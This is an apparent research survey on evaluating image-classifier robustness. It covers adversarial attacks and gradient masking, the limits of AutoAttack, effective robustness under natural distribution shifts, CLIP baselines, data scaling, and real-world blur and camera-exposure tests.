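Researchers who want to support a claim of robustness usually begin with PGD, using many steps and several restarts. Adding steps does not replace running a different attack. Going from 20 to 100 steps lowered the accuracy of the standard ViT-B by only a quarter of a point, while AutoAttack lowered it by more than four points.

Black-box attacks use only the network's outputs, so gradient masking does not stop them. SPSA estimates a gradient by changing the image in random directions and recording how the loss changes. Square makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help the attack. A "zero-order" version of PGD changes blocks of pixels and computes the slope from the difference in loss. These attacks need many runs of the network per image, and they should be weaker than PGD on networks with unmasked gradients.

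AutoAttack combines four attacks so that users do not have to tune each one. Its standard version includes two forms of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, one using the ordinary loss and the other a different loss. The other two attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

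Some results are warnings that a network masks its gradients, and Gomes used these four:

- A black-box attack does more damage than an attack that uses gradients.
- An attack with no budget at all leaves some images correctly classified.
- Accuracy does not fall as the budget grows.
- Accuracy is far higher under a single-step attack than under a many-step one.

The last sign has to be interpreted carefully, because the ordinary network in the CIFAR-10 table shows it too, with 43% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD. In an ordinary network, the gap means that FGSM is a poor attack. It indicates a worse problem when the designers present the network as a defence and cite its FGSM score.

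It is hard to judge an attack's strength from its name without knowing its settings. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) lists the accuracy of the transformer DeiT-S, trained on a 100-class version of ImageNet, under twelve attacks. Its accuracy was 24.4% under FGSM, 11.3% under a variant of FGSM with a random start, and 50.6% under CW, which searches for a small change sufficient to fool the network. In the tests by Çağatan and colleagues, ResNet-50's accuracy under CW was 0.02%. The networks and images differ, but a gap of that size is probably mostly due to how long each team ran the search and how large a change it accepted.

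### How PGD and AutoAttack have been misled

PGD follows gradients, so masking can defeat it as well. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 to demonstrate this, using CIFAR-10 images altered first by large random noise and then by one FGSM step. They also used label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the correct class from 100%. At their strongest reported setting, the targets were 25% for the correct class and about 8% for each of the nine others.

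Without label smoothing, 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 reduced this network's accuracy to zero, but with it, accuracy under PGD was about 75%. The researchers attribute this to a smooth, nearly flat loss surface close to the training images, which leaves PGD with hardly any direction to follow. When they took attack directions from a second network that did not mask its gradients, the robustness of published defences that use heavy label smoothing dropped considerably. Those defences had generally passed the usual tests for masking. The same combination of noise and smoothing produced much less masking when the team trained with ten attack steps instead of one.

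Two published defences in the tests by Gomes fit this account. Feature Scatter scored 67.5% and Adversarial Interpolation 73.5% under PGD at 8/255, but both scored 39% under AutoAttack. SPSA did not expose the weakness of either defence, since they scored 67% and 73% against it.

AutoAttack can also fail. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier with frozen weights. They trained the denoiser on PGD images for at most one pass over the data, at a very low learning rate, and it learned to return each image almost unchanged. They then attacked the combination at 4/255 on 200 ImageNet images, so most figures have a margin of error of eight to ten points either way.

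| Network | No attack | PGD, 50 steps | Gradient attacks of AutoAttack | Square | PGD that skips the denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 alone | 69% | 0% | – | 2% | – |
| ResNet-18 with denoiser | 70% | 68% | 28% | 2% | 0% |
| ViT alone | 83% | 0% | – | 18% | – |
| ViT with denoiser | 82% | 79% | 48% | 21% | 0% |

The last column shows how robust the combined networks really are. Because the denoiser hardly alters the image, the attacker can leave the denoiser out when computing the gradient, and the complete network still misclassifies every resulting image. An attack designed for a particular defence is called adaptive.

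Adding Square largely fixes AutoAttack's failure on a single network, cutting the ResNet-18's accuracy to 2%. The team then combined three such networks into an ensemble that uses one at random each time it processes an image. Square tests which random changes help, but this is unreliable when the output also varies with the choice of network. The best of these ensembles scored 82% on clean images, 63% under AutoAttack with Square added, and 0% under the adaptive attack.

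Boytsov and colleagues note that AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects a random element in a network, but that users can easily miss the warning. The version it recommends for such networks contains only gradient attacks, which masking defeats. AutoAttack did work well on some random ensembles. On mixtures of three different adversarially trained designs without denoisers, it brought accuracy 17 to 35 points lower than ordinary PGD did.

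### RobustBench results for ImageNet

RobustBench is a public ranking of defences by accuracy under AutoAttack, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. It excludes networks with random elements, so the ensembles with denoisers would have been ineligible.

In their 2024 comparison, Boytsov and colleagues report that the best ImageNet entry had 59.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and 78.9% on clean images. Two years earlier, the researchers who adversarially trained the Swin-B had described its 38.6% as a record. Newer entries may have raised the best figure since.

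An ordinary network scores about 0% at this budget, so adversarial training has achieved a great deal. But the 2024 leader still loses about a quarter of its correct answers to changes of at most four brightness steps. Its 59.6% is also an upper bound on its robust accuracy, because an adaptive attack might lower it, though the bound is much tighter than any FGSM score. The ensembles that scored 63% and then 0% show how large the error can be in a bad case. Such a collapse is much less likely for a network with plain adversarial training and no denoiser or random element, since many groups have attacked networks of this type for years.

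### When FGSM at a tiny budget is still informative

FGSM is useful as a cheap measure of local sensitivity, meaning how strongly a network's output reacts to very small changes. The linear approximation makes this precise. Let $M$ be the margin between the score of the correct class and the highest other score. A change within the budget can lower $M$ by at most about $\epsilon\sum_i|\partial M/\partial x_i|$, so the classifier should hold up as long as

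$$\epsilon < \frac{M}{\sum_i |\partial M/\partial x_i|}.$$

Accuracy under FGSM at a tiny budget is roughly the share of images that satisfy this condition. An image can fail it because the network's margin is small or because the network's scores change quickly with the pixels. For ResNet-50, half of the correct answers fail at a budget of about a quarter of a brightness step.

Networks with similar accuracy on clean images can differ widely in accuracy under FGSM. Among the networks that Çağatan and colleagues tested, a supervised ResNet-50 and one trained with the method DINO reach 76.1% and 75.3% on clean images. Under FGSM at a quarter step, their accuracy falls to 38.8% and 24.7%.

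At 1/255, FGSM greatly overstated the accuracy of these eight ResNet-50 networks, but it ranked them in the same order as 20-step PGD, apart from ties. Mao and colleagues similarly used FGSM to choose components for a transformer, and the finished network also did better under PGD. Their small model with all the improvements scored 28.2% under PGD at 1/255, compared with 16.7% for the similarly sized DeiT-S.

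Comparisons between different designs are less reliable. In Mao's tests, the transformer TNT-S and a ResNet-50 modified to reduce aliasing (distortion from coarse sampling) score almost the same under FGSM, 33.2% and 32.9%, but 4.2% and 13.5% under PGD. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that the order could even reverse. They tested 1,000 validation images with perturbations of one brightness step, using an eight-step PGD. Among networks first trained on a collection of about 12.8 million images, ResNets did better than transformers under FGSM and worse under PGD. They suspect this is because the transformers' first layer processes the image in large square patches, so a single gradient tends to form patterns that span a whole patch and make FGSM more effective.

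Accuracy under FGSM is a meaningful measure of sensitivity only for networks that were not trained against FGSM or a close relative of it. It may also be misleading for networks trained with heavy label smoothing. Running PGD on a few hundred of the images takes little compute and shows whether the two attacks agree at the chosen budget. At 0.25/255, accuracy under the two attacks should differ by a few points at most. If it is much higher under FGSM than under PGD, the FGSM score no longer describes the network's sensitivity.

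## Whether passing one test predicts passing another

Few developers run every robustness test, so it would help to know whether models that score well on corrupted or attacked images also score well on new photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They found that top-1 accuracy on the original validation set predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and that scores on corrupted or attacked images add little to that prediction.

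### 204 models and 213 test conditions

The paper lists 78 of the models as standard classifiers, trained on ImageNet's usual training images without aiming for robustness. Another 86 include a robustness intervention, such as adversarial training or altered training images, and 30 were trained on far more data. These counts add up to only 194.

Taori and colleagues divide the test conditions into natural shifts, which use unmodified photographs or video frames, and synthetic shifts, which alter existing images to test robustness.

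Four of the seven natural tests contain pictures gathered differently from ImageNet's: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes; 113 classes shared with ImageNet) and two sets of single video frames. Two more use neighbouring frames from the same videos. The last, ImageNet-A, contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Where a test covers fewer than 1,000 classes, the team compares accuracy on it with accuracy on the same classes of the validation set.

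The synthetic tests include 38 corruption conditions, many of them counted twice, once generated in code and once read from stored files. They also include a version of ImageNet in the style of paintings and four PGD attacks of 100 steps each. Two attacks change each pixel value by at most 0.5/255 or 2/255. The other two limit the L2 norm of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) to 0.1 or 0.5. To save computing time, the team attacked most models on only a tenth of the validation images.

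### Taking ordinary accuracy out of the comparison

Suppose model A scores 80% on the original images and 75% on a shifted set, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on the shifted set, but only because it started ten points higher. Its accuracy fell by 14 points and A's by five. Taori and colleagues call A the more robust of the two.

This matters because many papers present higher accuracy on a robustness test as proof that a method works, when the method may have made the model better at everything. Comparing accuracy drops has the same problem. On the 2019 linear fit for ImageNetV2, a model with 70% ordinary accuracy loses 12.5 points and one with 80% loses 11.4, so any gain in ordinary accuracy would look like a small gain in robustness.

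Effective robustness is accuracy on the shifted set beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts. Let $\text{acc}_1$ be a model's accuracy on the original images and $\text{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the shifted ones. Then

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy of a typical standard model with the same ordinary accuracy. To find $\beta$, the team converts accuracies to logits and fits a straight line through the standard models only.

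The two-model example has no baseline, but the 2019 line can serve as one. It predicts 68.6% for A and 79.7% for B, so A's effective robustness is +6.4 points and B's is −3.7.

Relative robustness measures what an intervention did to one model. If $f'$ is the model with the intervention and $f$ the same model without it,

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f).$$

A useful intervention must have both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness, because a model can gain effective robustness by getting worse. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes how replacing some of a classifier's answers with random guesses can do this. Randomising half of ResNet-152's answers lowers its accuracy from 78.3% to about 39.2% on the original images and from 67.0% to about 33.6% on ImageNetV2. For a model with 39.2% accuracy on the original images, a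 probit line through the weakest and strongest models of the 2019 study predicts only about 29% on ImageNetV2. The randomised classifier therefore has an effective robustness of about four points, but a relative robustness of −33 points.

### Models above the line on ImageNetV2

On ImageNetV2, the standard models lie very close to their line, with an $r^2$ (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) that rounds to 1.00. The $r^2$ is 0.95 for ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 for the two sets of single video frames.

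Among models at least as accurate as a ResNet-50, the main ones above the ImageNetV2 line were all trained on far more data, but extra data did not guarantee a gain.

| Model | Extra training data | Original accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet images from 11,000 classes | 76.2% | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion Instagram images | 85.1% | +1.5 |
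| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million images held by Google | 88.3% | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | 79.2% | −0.2 |
| BiT ResNet-101, three times as wide | ImageNet images from up to 21,841 classes | 84.8% | −1.4 |

These gains are small. EfficientNet-L2 loses 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the 8.6 the line predicts. Standard models also deviate from the line by up to about a point, with GoogLeNet at +1.0 and EfficientNet-B0 at −0.8. At 80% accuracy, sampling error on 10,000 images is about ±0.8 points, but all the models are tested on the same images, so part of that error shifts the models and the line together.

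The ResNet-152 at the top of the table also shows why both measures are needed. It scores about 66.4% on ImageNetV2, about 2.1 points above the 64.3% that the line predicts from its ordinary accuracy. But the standard ResNet-152 scores 67.0%, so the extra classes put the network well above the line without making it more accurate on the new photographs.

Taori's team tested the effect of data directly by training some networks on a half, a quarter, and so on down to a thirty-second of ImageNet's training images, and others on 500, 250 or 125 of its classes. Smaller training sets lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. Because only the amount of data changed, these experiments support a causal conclusion, but only for sets smaller than ImageNet and drawn from the same source. They don't show whether the Instagram models' gains come from the number of images, their variety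 or something else about how those models were made.

ImageNet-A follows a different pattern because its makers used a ResNet-50 to filter the images. Models less accurate than that ResNet-50 score close to the chance level of 0.5%. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point of ordinary accuracy comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. A drop on such a test therefore reflects the filtering model as much as the model being tested.

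### Corruption and attack scores as predictors

Raw scores on the different tests rise together. AlexNet, ResNet-50 and an EfficientNet-B7 rank in the same order on the original images, ImageNetV2 and corrupted images. A model's corruption score alone is therefore enough to make a fair guess at its ImageNetV2 score.

Taori and colleagues tested whether models that beat their baseline on synthetic changes also do so on natural ones. They used the correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none. They left out the standard models, which define the baseline.

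| Natural test | Correlation with corruption robustness | Correlation with PGD robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Single frames, ImageNet videos | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Single frames, YouTube videos | 0.52 | 0.36 |

A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation between models. The correlation may be low partly because there is so little variation to predict. Nearly all models have an effective robustness on ImageNetV2 between −1.4 and +2.1 points, and sampling error obscures differences of that size. The true correlation could be stronger, but it would account for a difference of a point or two of accuracy at most.

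An average over many corruptions can also hide individual corruptions that predict better. In the stored files, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 has a correlation of 0.56 with robustness to brightness and 0.55 with robustness to changes in colour saturation. Taori's team checked whether training for these corruptions helps. A ResNet-50 trained on brightened images had an effective robustness of −0.28 on ImageNetV2, against −0.36 for its baseline, and one trained on saturation changes had −0.27. Some other property of the models that handle brightness well must explain why they also do slightly better on new photographs.

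ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, is an exception. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has an effective robustness of +10.2 points on ImageNet-R, compared with −0.1 on ImageNetV2. One network that combines adversarial training with denoising layers has an effective robustness of +22.7 points on ImageNet-R and a relative robustness of +5.7. Robustness to synthetic changes can therefore carry over when the new images differ mainly in texture and style, which is not the main difference between ImageNetV2 and the original set.

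### How adversarial training affects the other scores

The table lists eight models from the paper's full results. The attack column gives the average score over the four PGD attacks, so it is not a worst-case score.

| Model and training | Original images | Corrupted images | PGD average | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ordinary | 56.5% | 21.6% | 24.1% | −0.3 |
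| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 41.6% | 21.2% | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment + AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | 33.7% | −0.1 |
| ResNet-50, Gaussian noise | 73.0% | 45.6% | 43.9% | +0.2 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training at 4/255 | 62.4% | 32.4% | 60% | +0.5 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training at 8/255 | 47.9% | 23.9% | 47.0% | +1.4 |
| EfficientNet-B6, ordinary | 84.1% | 63.4% | 34.3% | +0.1 |
| EfficientNet-B6, AdvProp | 84.8% | 68.7% | 50.7% | +0.8 |

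The ordinary ResNet-50 scores 21.2% under attack even though it fails on nearly every image at 1/255, so most of that score must come from the two L2 attacks, which are mild.

The ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 keeps 98% of its correct answers under the average attack. Under corruption it keeps only half, slightly less than the ordinary ResNet-50's 55%. Its accuracy on corrupted images is 17.7 points lower than the ordinary model's, so its relative robustness is strongly negative. It is still more accurate than AlexNet on corrupted images despite being less accurate on clean ones, so it would look robust if compared only with models of similar clean accuracy.

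The adversarially trained ResNet-50 has an effective robustness of +1.4 on ImageNetV2, among the highest in the study. But the ordinary ResNet-50 scores about 63.5% there, and the adversarially trained one would score at least 15 points lower even if its accuracy did not drop on the new photographs.

Networks trained against PGD also do worse on images with reduced contrast, which changes an image smoothly over large areas. The Inception-v3 trained on Gaussian noise had the same weakness. Training on pixel-level changes seems to improve performance on other fine changes but worsen it on broad ones.

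In the table, training with Gaussian noise also doubles accuracy under attack, whereas random noise gave almost no protection on handwritten digits. The attacks here are far smaller, and a network may well learn to ignore tiny random changes and gain some protection against tiny changes in the worst direction.

AdvProp adds attacked images to the training data, mainly to raise ordinary accuracy. An EfficientNet-B6 trained this way scores higher in every column than one trained without AdvProp but with the same design and other augmentation. The gain is 5.2 points under corruption and 16.4 under attack. The loss of ordinary accuracy therefore comes from the way researchers usually do adversarial training for a large perturbation budget, not from attacked images as such. The attack score is an average over four small attacks, so it doesn't show whether AdvProp would stay accurate at 4/255.

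### Neighbouring video frames

Consecutive frames of a video are nearly identical to a person, but a classifier may recognise an object in one frame and miss it in the next. The two neighbouring-frame tests measure how often this happens. For each chosen frame $i$, let $B_i$ be that frame and up to 20 similar frames around it. The classifier scores a point only if it is right on all of them:

$$A_{\text{frames}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{j\in B_i}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_j) = y_i\big].$$

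The minimum makes this a worst-case measure, like adversarial accuracy, except that the changes come from a moving camera or object. One test uses 1,109 frames from ImageNet's video collection, and the other uses 2,530 from YouTube. Taori and colleagues use accuracy on the chosen frames alone as the ordinary accuracy.

Robustness to PGD predicts effective robustness well on videos, with a correlation of 0.84 on the ImageNet videos and 0.70 on the YouTube videos. Adversarially robust models lie above the line by an average of 6.7 points on the first and 4.9 on the second. A network that barely reacts to small changes in pixel values is also less likely to change its answer between similar frames.

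But these networks recognise fewer objects to begin with. Among the ResNet-50 variants, average relative robustness was −8.5 points on the ImageNet videos and −0.7 on the YouTube videos, so the ordinary network usually got more frames right in the worst case. Among the models trained on more data, only EfficientNet-L2 combined high accuracy with substantial effective robustness (+2.4 and +7.4 points on the same two video sets). It was trained partly on labels that another network assigned, a method known as self-training, which Taori's team suggest studying further.

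Gu and colleagues had earlier found correlations near 0.95 between stability on YouTube videos and accuracy under colour changes such as brightness and saturation. Taori's team found correlations between 0.1 and 0.5 once they controlled for ordinary accuracy, which raises both scores. From the strong raw correlation, one would expect training on colour changes to make a model more stable on video, but it hardly helped in their test. A ResNet-50 trained on saturation changes lost only one point when the colours changed, compared with 12 for the baseline, but it lost 18 points on neighbouring video frames, compared with 19.

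### Where the straight line holds

Miller and colleagues tested how widely accuracy on the original test set predicts accuracy on shifted data. They trained more than 3,000 models, ran 100,000 evaluations and fitted straight lines to the accuracies on the probit scale. These lines account for 99.6% of the variation between 219 models on ImageNetV2, at least 99% on several replacements for CIFAR-10, and 98.4% on satellite photographs from later years. Nearest-neighbour methods and other classifiers that predate deep learning fall on the same lines as neural networks. Changing a network's size, its training time or the number of training images moves it along the line.

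The linear relationship does not hold in other cases. Camelyon17 contains tissue samples, some with breast cancer and some without, and its test images come from a hospital that supplied no training images. Networks that all score 95% at the training hospitals score anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Among the CIFAR-10 corruptions, fog gives a nearly perfect linear fit, while Gaussian noise gives one of the worst, with an $R^2$ of 0.44.

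A simple model accounts for much of this. Suppose each image is a point with $d$ coordinates. The two classes form round clouds centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, each with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ decides by the sign of $\theta\cdot x$. Its accuracy is $\Phi\big(\theta\cdot\mu / (\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)\big)$. Now let the shift scale the centre by $\alpha$, move it by a distance $\beta$ in some direction $\Delta$, and multiply the spread by $\gamma$. Then

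$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The first term is the same straight line for every classifier. The second term depends on how closely the shift's direction aligns with the classifier's weights. If the shift is unrelated to the classifier, this alignment is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is tiny for images.

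With $\alpha = 0.7$, $\beta = 0.5$, $\gamma = \sigma = 1$ and $d$ = 100,000, a classifier with 90% ordinary accuracy scores 81.5% after a shift in a random direction, and the alignment term changes this by about 0.04 percentage points. An adversary who knows the weights can make the alignment −1, which cuts accuracy to 65%. The same $\sqrt{d}$ advantage makes FGSM much more effective than random noise. It also explains why ordinary accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy under attack, since an attack, unlike a new collection of photographs, depends on the particular network.

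The model explains two other departures from the line. Extra training data may contain information about $\Delta$, so a classifier trained on it can rise above the line. The linear relationship also fails when the shift changes the shape of the clouds, not only their size. Gaussian noise adds equal variation in every direction, while photographs vary far more in some directions than in others. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 images, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

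*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong training labels combined with many irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data. The paper proves this for linear classifiers by deriving a lower bound on their error under the shift.

A linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under one shift is therefore good evidence only that the relationship will hold under similar shifts. Where it holds, a developer can choose the model with the highest ordinary accuracy. With data from a new hospital or under a deliberate attack, that rule could select a model that fails completely.

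### CLIP and the choice of baseline

CLIP, a model that matches images with text, brought larger gains than earlier models. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced it, reports that zero-shot CLIP closes up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on shifted sets. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) confirms that every CLIP model tested has positive effective robustness on natural shifts. The models are also more accurate than standard networks on all of those sets except ImageNetV2, where standard networks already do fairly well. CLIP generally brought no improvement on other kinds of shift.

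Feuer and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy on natural and artificial shifts can differ widely. CLIP's ViT-L/14 kept an average of 93.8% of its ImageNet accuracy on natural shifts but only 67.6% on artificial ones. EfficientNet-L2 kept 81.9% on artificial shifts, the best result, and 80.7% on natural ones. So a model can do well on the natural tests and poorly on the artificial ones, the opposite of what Taori found for augmented networks.

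CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in its data, its use of text, its size and its lack of training on ImageNet's labels. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) separates the effects of data and text by comparing CLIP models trained on ImageNet pictures and their original captions with ordinary classifiers trained on the same pictures. Both kinds followed roughly the same line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on other test sets, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Learning from text is therefore not enough to explain that robustness, and the training images are the most likely explanation.

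Further training on ImageNet labels reduces the advantage. The original CLIP paper found that it almost entirely disappeared in a fully supervised setting, while *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that it shrank after fine-tuning but remained significant. These results come from different models and adaptation methods, so they need not conflict.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, object to the measure itself. The baseline assumes that ImageNet accuracy reflects how well a model does on images like those it was trained on. But a model trained on web photographs scores lower on ImageNet than on web photographs, so the baseline predicts a low score on ImageNetV2, and the model beats that prediction.

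They showed this with models trained on ImageNet and on YFCC, a set of 15 million captioned images. Judged by ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models looked more robust on ImageNetV2. Judged by accuracy on a test set made from YFCC, the ImageNet models did. Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from both, fitting a plane instead of a line:

$$\text{logit}(\beta) = w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b,$$

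where $x$ and $y$ are the accuracies on the two test sets. The table gives average effective robustness in points, for models that Shi's team trained on 15 million YFCC or LAION images and for larger LAION models that they downloaded from the OpenCLIP project.

| Models | Test | ImageNet baseline only | Both baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC-trained | ImageNetV2 | +1.7 | −0.2 |
| YFCC-trained | Average of four sets | +2.6 | +0.8 |
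| LAION-trained | ImageNetV2 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| LAION-trained | Average of four sets | +6.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenCLIP on LAION | ImageNetV2 | +4.7 | +0.4 |
| OpenCLIP on LAION | ImageNet-R | +39.8 | +7.5 |

The plane also predicts more accurately than the line, with an average error on ImageNetV2 of about half a point rather than 1.3 to 1.4 points. On ImageNet-R, $R^2$ for the LAION comparison rose from 0.22 with the line to 0.98 with the plane.

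This is a strong argument against crediting CLIP with a special ability to generalise. It doesn't change CLIP's accuracy, so a developer who needs to classify new photographs should still prefer the model that gets more of them right. The correction is also limited as a causal argument. If varied training data improves accuracy on both web images and ImageNetV2, then holding web accuracy fixed removes part of the data's effect along with the bias. A second baseline can show that two scores move together, but not which change in training raised them.

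The method also has practical limits. It requires a test set that matches each model's training data, which is impossible when that data is private. Shi's team labelled their YFCC and LAION test images automatically from the captions. The shifted sets may also be more familiar to web-trained models than to others. Shi and colleagues acknowledge all three problems.

### More images or larger models

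Models trained on more images also tend to be larger, so comparing finished models easily confuses the effects of data and size. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their "attacks" were colour changes, two kinds of geometric mask, objects pasted on new backgrounds, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, none of which uses gradients. The results therefore apply to corruptions and natural shifts, and do not show how the models would do under FGSM or PGD.

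The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change. Averaged over the six categories, and with $x$ as the number of training images, it follows

$$\text{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} x.$$

Each tenfold increase in data is associated with a rate 3.2 points lower, which amounts to about 13.5 points across the study's full range of 1.2 million to 22 billion images.

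The logarithms of data size and model size have a correlation of 0.59 in this sample. When the researchers fitted both at once, ten times more data was associated with a gain of only 0.46 points, and ten times more parameters with a gain of 12.5 points. By that estimate, the full range of data sizes accounts for about two points.

The second estimate is less certain than it looks. With 36 models and two quantities that rise together, a few unusual models can change the two slopes a good deal, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. Some of its own comparisons fit the first estimate better. Two CLIP models of the same size, made by the same procedure (MetaCLIP) from 400 million and 2.5 billion images, have rates of 27.1% and 24.3%, a difference of 2.8 points for about six times as much data.

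The kind of training data also seems to matter. DINOv2-G had the lowest rate, 10.3%, after training on 142 million carefully selected images, while SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many came close. Two CLIP models of equal size, each trained on about two billion images from different collections, scored 24.0% and 18.5%. However, the training runs were not otherwise identical, so differences in method could account for some of the gap.

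Models that did well on one kind of image change often did not do well on another. On the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions, the CLIP model trained on two billion quality-filtered images (DFN-2B) had a lower error rate than the 400-million-image MetaCLIP model (41.6% against 51.6%), but its error rate was higher under the heaviest circular mask (87.7% against 83.0%). Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the filter had removed pictures of partly hidden objects.

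They also tested this directly by fine-tuning ResNet-50s on images covered with coloured geometric masks. The networks then did better on masks of other shapes, with error rates below 16% on masks made of five-sided and twenty-sided polygons, compared with 38.7% and 46.8% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Their accuracy on clean images stayed between 75% and 77%. But the protection held mainly for the colours used in training, and the networks still misclassified images covered with masks of the same kind in new colours.

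## Whether the scores predict results on real photographs and applied tasks

CLIP, the augmented ResNets and the adversarially trained networks each do well on some tests and poorly on others. These tests mostly use web photographs or computer-altered images, whereas applications use other images, such as phone pictures taken in poor light, clinical scans or photographs of diseased leaves. Several research groups have measured how well the standard scores predict results on such images.

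### Blurred photographs

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, searched Flickr for the names of ImageNet classes with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. They compared ten networks' error rates on these photographs with their average error on the four kinds of blur in ImageNet-C. The table shows seven of the ten networks, with gains relative to the ordinary ResNet-50.

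| Network | Error on synthetic blur | Error on real blur | Gain, synthetic (points) | Gain, real (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 65% | 58.7% | – | – |
| ResNet-50, about ten times more training images | 59% | 54.8% | 6 | 3.9 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 54% | 54.4% | 11 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% | 10 | 4.5 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment + AugMix | 45% | 51.7% | 20 | 7.0 |
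| ResNet-50, adversarial training at 4/255 | 74% | 71.6% | −9 | −12.9 |
| ResNet-152, ordinary | 58% | 54.3% | 7 | 4.4 |

The tests on synthetic and real blur put 41 of the 45 possible pairs of networks in the same order, so synthetic blur is a good guide to which network does better on real blur, but a poor guide to how much better. The best training method reduced error by 20 points on synthetic blur but only seven on real blur, and the network trained with it still misclassifies half of the blurred photographs.

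The synthetic test also overstates the benefit of augmentation. The larger network and the larger training set kept nearly two thirds of their synthetic-test gains on real photographs, while AugMix, DeepAugment and their combination kept between 35% and 45%. AugMix beats ResNet-152 by four points on synthetic blur but ties with it on real blur. This fits the finding by Mintun's team that part of the benefit of augmentation is specific to ImageNet-C. These percentages are rough, because an error rate measured on 1,000 photographs has a margin of about three points either way.

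Hendrycks and colleagues present the result as evidence against the finding by Taori's team that robustness to synthetic changes is a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. Both findings can be true, because ImageNetV2 contains few badly blurred pictures and a network that handles blur well therefore gains little on it.

### Real cameras and real light

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, tested classifiers on images damaged inside the camera. They showed 2,000 pictures from 200 ImageNet classes on a large screen in a dark room and photographed each one many times, with the ceiling lamps on and off. Some shots used automatic exposure. For the others they varied the sensor's sensitivity to light (ISO), the shutter speed and the width of the lens opening. The resulting set, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs. The table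 gives top-1 accuracy on its test half.

| Network | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average of 27 manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-50, more data, DeepAugment + AugMix | 87.0% | 53.3% | 61.4% | 84.0% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.3% | 62.0% | 66.2% | 86.8% |
| SwinV2-B (transformer) | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
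| OpenCLIP, largest version | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2, largest version | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B3 are two points apart on the original pictures but 30 points apart under automatic exposure. SwinV2-B does better than EfficientNet-B3 on the original pictures but slightly worse on the photographs.

ResNet-50's 32.2% is probably not the accuracy a phone user would get. A bright screen in a dark room is difficult for automatic exposure, and ResNet-50 reaches 80.1% at the best manual setting, so most of its loss comes from exposure and little from photographing a screen. The researchers chose the best setting using the test results, so the accuracies in the last column are slightly optimistic.

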